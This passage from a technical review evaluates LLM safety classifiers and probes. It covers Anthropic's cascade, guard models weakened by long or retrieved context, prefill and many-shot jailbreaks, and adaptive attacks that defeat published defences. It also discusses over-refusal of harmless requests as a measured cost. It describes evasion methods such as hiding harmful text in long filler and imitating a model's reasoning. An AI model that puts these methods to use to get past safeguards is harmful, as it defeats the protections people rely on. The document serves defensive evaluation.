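A probe has to give a verdict at every token, but the training labels describe whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training pushes the score for that paragraph towards 50%, although nothing in it is harmful. The researchers made two changes to deal with this. The first smooths the raw scores by averaging them over the last $M = 16$ tokens:

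$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

As an invented example, if fifteen tokens score −1 and one scores 8, the average is −0.44 and the probe does not trigger. It does trigger if all sixteen tokens score 1. In practice, the system keeps a running average instead, which requires storing only one number.

The second change gives each position a weight in the training loss:

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

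With $\tau = 1$, three positions that score −3, −3 and 2 get weights of about 0.7%, 0.7% and 98.7%. In a harmful exchange, training therefore concentrates on the part that already looks harmful and mostly ignores the harmless beginning. It concentrates on the probe's worst false alarm when the exchange is harmless. Each change helped alone, and the two together worked best.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, the best probe let through about 1.4%, close to the result of a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, because their errors overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers. In the production system, an exchange that the probe passes on to the classifier gets the score $0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$.

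### What the production system achieved

In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran the production system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, a trial run alongside the normal service. It flagged 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. This includes every query it would have refused, rightly or wrongly, so the rate of needless refusals could be lower. In the table, a high-risk weakness is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The computing column counts only the computing used by the safeguards.

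| System | High-risk weaknesses | Attempts | Weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on production traffic | Computing, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Cascade with a probe (production) | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

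The clearest gain is the saving in compute. If the system in the first row uses about as much compute as the one from 2025, the production system adds less than 1% to the compute needed to run the main model.

Refusals fell by less than the paper's introduction suggests. The introduction compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the paper's table gives the older design a rate of 0.073%. Cunningham and colleagues do not explain the gap between the two older figures, though their methods point to a reason. The 0.073% comes from a system they rebuilt, with thresholds that allowed a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. In 2025 the researchers accepted a rate of up to 5% on single-turn WildChat prompts. They also measured the rise in refusals on a small sample of conversations, while the newer figure covers production traffic in the system's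 first week. On the like-for-like figures, refusals fell by about a third, and the two systems in between refused less than the production system.

The four systems' weakness rates are based on 13, 2, 5 and 1 findings. If the production system were no better than the first, attackers would be expected to find 3.7 high-risk weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. So the single weakness found in about 1,736 hours does not prove that the probe made the system safer than the others. The evidence is stronger for the exchange design as a whole, since the three newer systems together had 8 weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, less than half the older design's rate.

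The conditions also changed between campaigns. For the last two systems, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants practice questions with marking guides, which probably helped them. It also replaced four of the eight questions, perhaps with harder ones. Experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks that its participants had missed. These worked against the cascade of two classifiers, but finding them took substantial effort and automated tools.

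### Can the context sway the classifier as well?

An exchange classifier is more accurate because it reads the context, but this also makes it less independent, and independence is part of the appeal of a separate classifier. Most exchange classifiers are language models, so long or misleading text could affect them too.

Surrounding context does affect many public guard models. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid harmful passages in harmless Wikipedia text and tested 15 guards. On average, the share of harmful samples the guards caught fell by about 50 percentage points as the text grew from 256 to 32,768 words. Their accuracy on safe text hardly changed, so the longer text mostly made them miss harm. Length alone did less damage. Detection fell from 85% to 68% when the filler was copies of the harmful passage, but from 76% to 25% when it was harmless text. Using real multi-turn chats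 as filler also weakened detection, which suggests that a long, harmless conversation can hide a harmful turn from a guard.

The same study tested six of the guards on many-shot prompts. On average, they caught 93.3% of the shorter prompts but 39.4% of prompts 16 times as long. Dilution is an unlikely explanation, because the examples are themselves harmful. One guard, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, caught only 10.6% of the prompts because 88.1% of its outputs were not valid verdicts. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the examples taking over its output format. A provider could block any prompt that produces an invalid verdict, but this would also refuse some harmless prompts that contain many examples.

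This weakness is not universal. Two other guards, Qwen3Guard on its strict setting and PolyGuard, caught at least 99.7% of the many-shot prompts.

Even a short harmless addition can change a classifier's verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) added Wikipedia passages to 6,795 harmful questions, as a system that looks up documents for the model would. This changed 10.9% of the verdicts on the questions, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. A second test kept the reply the same and changed only the passages beside the question. The five classifiers tested changed their verdicts in 8.4% of cases. This test comes closest to directly measuring whether context sways a classifier, although the added passages were harmless.

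One passage had nearly the same effect as ten, so She and colleagues doubt that length is the main cause. The two studies may agree more than they appear to, because a question is often a single sentence, and even one long passage makes it a small part of the text. Asking the classifiers to reason harder, or telling them about the added documents, barely helped.

### Checking the text in pieces

A simple remedy for dilution is to split a long text into pieces, classify each one and block the text if any piece looks harmful. With this method, all six guards in the many-shot test caught every prompt. But those prompts were all attacks, so the test could not measure false alarms, which tend to multiply with the number of pieces. If a classifier wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of harmless pieces and its errors are independent, it flags a harmless text of $N$ pieces with probability

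$$1 - (1-f)^N$$

If a classifier wrongly flags a fraction $f = 0.1\%$ of harmless pieces, a harmless 32,000-word document split into 125 pieces has about a 12% chance of being flagged. Real errors are probably not independent, which would lower the figure. Chen and colleagues limited the problem by adjusting the piece size to the length of the text, and detection improved overall on a mixed set of safe and harmful samples. Splitting also removes context, so a harmful request spread over several pieces can get through.

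In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) reached a similar solution for Google's probes, which were meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained their main probes only on short prompts because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. A basic probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so a harmful sentence at the start or end of a prompt containing several software projects hardly changes the average. The probe they selected averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. The table gives the share of attacks each classifier missed and, in the last column, its false alarms on ordinary short prompts.

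| Classifier | Short attacks | Long-context attacks | Multi-turn attacks | Attacks rewritten as stories | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe averaging the whole prompt | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 1.05% |
| Standard attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 0.3% |
| Selected probe, ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 0.3% |

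Shorter windows nearly solved the long-context problem, but they helped much less when no single stretch of text was plainly harmful, as in the multi-turn attacks, which began innocently and escalated. A language model did better on those attacks, but running one on all traffic is expensive. Google therefore also used a cascade, which sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It made fewer errors overall than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide.

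Kramár and colleagues write that this work informed the probes now running in Gemini, but that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. They studied only probes that score the prompt, which would miss harm that appears only in the reply. OpenAI has also used two stages. Cunningham and colleagues report that in its 2025 systems, a fast filter first detects whether a conversation touches on a sensitive subject such as biology, and a classifier that needs more compute then judges the conversations the filter selects.

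### The gap in the evidence on prefills and forged turns

A probe is less independent than a separate model because it reads the activations of the model under attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that as they included more of the preceding conversation, classifiers trained on such activations marked less of the same harmful reply as harmful. In a cascade, an exchange that the probe passes as safe never reaches the second classifier, so the same weakness could let a forged history through without a second check. Anthropic may have reduced the problem by including multi-turn attacks in its training data, which Bullwinkel and colleagues did not. However, its comparison of probes with other classifiers used exchanges of at most 20,000 tokens, and a many-shot prompt with 256 examples can be longer.

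Neither Anthropic paper reports a separate success rate for prefills or forged assistant turns. Participants in the later programme attacked the system through an API, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model the production classifiers guarded, accepted prefills at the time. Some of the 198,000 attempts may therefore have used prefills, but the paper reports only a single total.

A direct test would place the same harmful reply after a plain request, a long prefill, a forged history and several hundred examples in turn, and compare the classifier's scores. If the scores hardly differed, the classifier would be independent of the context for this purpose. She et al. have already used this design with harmless documents, so it should not be difficult to adapt.

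### Where classifiers apply

A classifier runs outside the weights, so it doesn't protect an open-weight model on a user's own computer. On a hosted system, it still depends on the surrounding software working. In Anthropic's first programme, one attack seemed to get answers to every question until the researchers found a bug that let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

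The strongest results also cover narrow subjects. Anthropic's classifiers target weapons of mass destruction and Google's target cyberattacks, so they probably wouldn't block the insults or deceptive answers that Anthropic drew out of its models with many-shot prompts. Developers can write more rules, but each new subject brings more borderline questions. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to the prototype's broader weapons rules, the system refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic, compared with a rise of 0.38 points for chemical weapons alone.

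## How far can the reported success rates be trusted and compared?

Researchers count successes in different ways. Anthropic reported weaknesses per thousand attempts on its classifiers, while Yang and colleagues took one answer to each request and reported the share that were harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that comparisons of attack success rates often don't support conclusions about which system is safer. They give the example of a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. A larger trial wouldn't help, because the two numbers measure different things.

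### How many tries count

Struppek and colleagues explain in full how they count successes. For each request, they generated five variants of each of 23 prefill strategies, making 115 prefills per request. A strategy succeeds on a request if at least one of its five variants gets a harmful answer. The best-strategy rate is the share of requests on which the most effective strategy succeeds. The any-strategy rate is the share of requests on which at least one of the 23 succeeds, which represents an attacker willing to try them all.

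An attacker who sends the plain request 115 times also gets 115 chances at a harmful answer, so the researchers tested that too. They split the answers into 23 groups of five and compared the best group with the best strategy.

| Model | Plain request, best group of 5 | Plain request, any of 115 | Prefill, best strategy | Prefill, any strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.6% | 83.2% | 96.1% | 99.4% |
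| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6% | 7.3% | 87.2% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 0.6% | 32.4% | 75.4% |

On DeepSeek-R1, prefills raise the attack success rate by 42.5 percentage points if the attacker has five tries and by 16.2 points if the attacker has 115. Without the success rate for attacks that don't use prefills, a reader might credit prefills with the whole 99.4%.

A low rate is harder to interpret when the attacker had only one try. Circuit breakers cut the success rate of prefills against Llama-3 to 3.3%. Suppose that figure came from a single try per request. Let $p_i$ be the chance that one try succeeds on request $i$, out of $N$ requests. After $k$ independent tries, the expected share of requests with at least one harmful answer is

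$$A_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

If every request has a 3.3% chance of succeeding on each try, 50 tries succeed on about 81% of requests and 115 tries on about 98%. If instead 3.3% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, the rate stays at 3.3% however many times the attacker tries. In an intermediate case, where a tenth of requests succeed a third of the time and the rest never do, the rate is about 3.3% after one try and 10% after 50.

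The plain requests in the table show that real models differ in this respect. If all requests had been equally easy on DeepSeek-R1, a rate of 53.6% after five tries would mean a chance of about 14% per try, and 115 tries would have succeeded on nearly every request. The measured rate after 115 tries was 83.2%, so about a sixth of the requests never produced a harmful answer. On Qwen3-Next Thinking, the rate was 0.6%, or one request out of 179, and the extra tries did not raise it.

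Sampling settings also affect success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues tested 100 harmful prompts while varying the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each word. The average success rate of a single try hardly changed except at the highest temperatures, but the chances for individual prompts became much more varied. Two settings can therefore give the same rate after one try and very different rates after many.

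Yang and colleagues tested J-Anchor with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. Repeating a request gives the same answer, so their results don't show what an attacker could get by turning on random sampling and trying again.

To tell which case holds, a reader needs the number of tries per request, the sampling settings, and either the number of successes for each request or the rates after one try and after many. The number of requests also matters. J-Anchor stopped every short prefill on the 100 AdvBench requests for all three main models, but an attack with a true success rate of 3% would still fail on all 100 requests about one time in twenty.

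The choice of requests can matter as much as the number of tries. With the same 115 tries and the same judges, DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83.2% of the 179 plain requests in the main test, which focused on weapons, but to 21.7% of the StrongREJECT requests.

### What the judge reads and how it scores

Struppek and colleagues used two guard models as judges. GPT-OSS-Safeguard rated how much an answer would help someone cause harm, and an answer had to score at least four out of five to count. Qwen3Guard only labelled answers as harmful or not. The main results use the lower of the two scores, so an answer counted only if both judges flagged it. The table shows the best-strategy rate, or the equivalent rate for plain requests, under each rule.

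| Test | GPT-OSS-Safeguard alone | Qwen3Guard alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, prefill | 96.6% | 100% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking, prefill | 87.7% | 97.2% | 32.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prefill in the reasoning stage | 19.6% | 64.2% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct, plain request | 7.8% | 69.8% | 5.6% |

The combined rate for Qwen3-Next Thinking can be far below both single rates because each request gets five answers. If one judge flags only the first answer and the other flags only the third, the request counts as a success under either judge alone but as a failure under the combined rule. The best strategy can also differ between judges. Struppek and colleagues present the combined rate as a cautious lower bound, which is reasonable for showing that attacks work, but in a paper about a defence the higher score would be the cautious choice.

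The choice of judge also affects the measured success of attacks on defended models. On Qwen3-8B with J-Anchor, 500-token prefills succeeded on 2.5% of HarmBench requests according to the main judge and 9.4% according to DeepSeek-Flash. On StrongREJECT, the main judge gave the higher rate, 11.5% against 4.5%. Rates of needless refusal vary with the judge as well. With no defence, Llama-3.1-8B refused 22.0% of the safe OKTest prompts according to WildGuard and 1.0% according to DeepSeek-Flash.

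Judge errors matter most when the true rate is low. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $s$ the share of harmful answers that the judge recognises, and $f$ the share of harmless answers that it wrongly calls harmful. The measured rate is then

$$\hat\alpha = s\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha)$$

For example, a hypothetical judge with $s = 90\%$ and $f = 3\%$ would measure a true rate of 90% as about 81%, and a true rate of zero as 3%. The difference between defences that score 1% and 3% could therefore come entirely from the judge's errors. A defence can also change the judge's error rates by producing fragments or garbled text, which are unlike the answers developers usually test judges on.

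The result also depends on which text the judge receives. A judge that reads a long harmful prefill along with the model's reply may report success even if the model added only a refusal. Struppek and colleagues and Yang and colleagues avoided this by not showing the judge the prefill. With reasoning models, it also matters whether the judge sees the reasoning. When Struppek and colleagues put prefills into the reasoning stage of DeepSeek-R1 and several other models, harmful material typically appeared in the reasoning, often followed by a refusal in the final answer. They counted these cases as successful attacks because the harmful material was usually well organised, often as step-by-step instructions or runnable code. A judge that read only the final answer would have counted many of them as failures.

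Studies need to state how they score broken output, because some defences produce it on purpose. In their test with DeepSeek-Flash, Yang and colleagues counted an empty reply as safe when the request was harmful and as a refusal when it was harmless. This rule seems right, because a defence that silences the model on harmless requests then has a higher over-refusal rate. Attacks can also produce unreadable text. Struppek and colleagues cleaned up replies before judging them because some of their prefills scattered emojis or punctuation through the words.

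Correctly judging an answer harmful gives little information about how useful it would be to an attacker. Struppek and colleagues compared successful prefill answers with answers from versions of the same models whose weights had been edited to remove refusals. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, preferred the prefill answers in 86.9% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120B. For the two Qwen3-Next models, it preferred the edited models' answers in 85.8% and 92.2% of pairs. The researchers did not check whether the harmful answers were factually correct, because that would have required sensitive expertise.

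### Static and adaptive tests

A static test uses a fixed set of attacks, usually ones that worked on earlier models. It can reveal a weak defence, but a good score may mean only that the attacks are out of date. Zou and colleagues used static attacks from HarmBench to choose the settings of their circuit breakers. They then tested against attacks they had not trained on, which is better than reusing the same ones, but those attacks were not designed to defeat circuit breakers.

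The broadest test with adaptive attacks is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. They tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences. They checked the successful cases by hand to make sure the attacks had not merely fooled the scoring.

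Circuit breakers were among the 12. Zou and colleagues had reported an average rate of 3.8% for Llama-3 across ten tests, nine of them attacks and one a plain request. The adaptive attack reached 100% on HarmBench requests. It worked through text, so the result goes beyond that of Schwinn and Geisler's earlier attack, which had to alter the numbers that represent the input. MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to ignore instructions hidden in outside data and so resembles hierarchy training, went from 2% under static attacks to 96% under adaptive ones. Two defences that add text to the prompt had static rates as low as 1% and adaptive rates above 95%. A third, which uses a computer-optimised prompt, had adaptive rates of 96% to 98%.

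Separate classifiers did little better. Attacks got past three of the four more than 90% of the time and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Many successful attacks contained nothing obviously harmful, so a stricter threshold would also have blocked more harmless text. The last two defences relied on a test hidden from the attacker, and attackers did better when they knew about it. Attacks on one of them, MELON, succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know its design and 95% when they did.

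More than 500 people in an online competition collectively had a 100% success rate on a selected set of defences and tasks, compared with 69% for an automated search. A low success rate for automated attacks alone is therefore weak evidence that a defence is safe.

Nasr and colleagues warn that their success rates are not comparable across defences, because each test followed the set-up of the original paper. They deliberately gave the attacker a large computing budget, so the rates show that a defence can fail but not how much computing an attacker needs to break it. Most of the 12 defences guard mainly against hidden instructions. The attacks found new wording for a prompt or for outside data, so the results don't show how the same defences handle a prefill or a forged turn. The 12 did not include stored histories, training on many-shot prompts, or methods that restore refusal at run time.

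The detectors were also simpler than Anthropic's classifiers. At least three of the four were small models trained on known attacks, so other classifiers may not fail as easily. Paid attackers made nearly 200,000 attempts against Anthropic's classifiers and found one high-risk weakness. Even a test that hard shows only that those attackers did not break the system more often, and Nasr and colleagues make the same point about all such tests.

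Adaptive testing has since become more common, but its thoroughness varies widely. Kariyappa and Suh let a model revise each attack up to eight times, which is a useful check, though eight revisions is few. Struppek and colleagues wrote a prefill that imitated Qwen3-Next Thinking's own reasoning, then ended the reasoning early. This prefill succeeded on 83.8% of requests, compared with 32.4% for the best general strategy. The main J-Anchor results include no attack designed to defeat J-Anchor, so its low rates should be treated with the same caution as the original rates of the 12 defences.

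### What the cost tests miss

Tests of usefulness have the same weakness as static attacks, since a defence can do well on a fixed set of tasks and fail on others. Circuit breakers hardly changed Llama-3's MT-Bench score and lowered its average on a group of other standard tests, including MMLU, only from 68.8 to 68.3. These tests are a sensible check for general damage, but MMLU is multiple choice and MT-Bench stops after two turns, so neither would reveal a model that breaks down in the tenth turn of a conversation about an illness.

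These tests have already missed some losses. For example, Lu and colleagues' retrained circuit breakers refused far more harmless requests, but MMLU scores hardly changed. Learning from examples also needs its own test, preferably with harmless examples that resemble harmful ones.

Over-refusal rates also depend on who sends the requests. If one message in 1,000 concerns drugs or infections, and a defence raises the refusal rate for those messages from 10% to 50%, the refusal rate over all traffic rises by only 0.04 percentage points, but nurses and chemists might find the system close to useless. Conversely, XSTest consists of prompts that sound dangerous or are borderline, so a 15% refusal rate there doesn't mean that an ordinary user is refused about once in every seven messages. A provider needs to measure refusals on both ordinary traffic and sensitive or borderline requests.

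Small error rates matter especially for agents, which carry out long tasks by calling tools. If a defence wrongly interrupts 0.2% of harmless steps, and the errors are independent, it interrupts about 18% of 100-step tasks, though a test of single questions would show a loss of only 0.2%. Zou and colleagues found no loss in ordinary tool use, but testing individual tool calls doesn't measure how errors accumulate over a long task.

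### A checklist for reading a claim

- How many tries did the attacker get per request, and did the comparison without the attack get as many?
- Do the researchers give the sampling settings, and the rates after one try and after many?
- How many requests did they use, and on what subjects?
- Who or what judged the answers, which text did the judge read, and did a person check a sample?
- How did they score empty, garbled or interrupted replies, both to harmful requests and to harmless ones?
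- Did anyone attack the defence knowing how it works, preferably people from outside the team that built it?
- Did the attacks include the kind of context at issue, such as a long tailored prefill, a forged turn or several hundred examples?
- Did the cost tests use the same settings as the safety tests, and did they cover borderline requests, long conversations, learning from examples and multi-step tasks?
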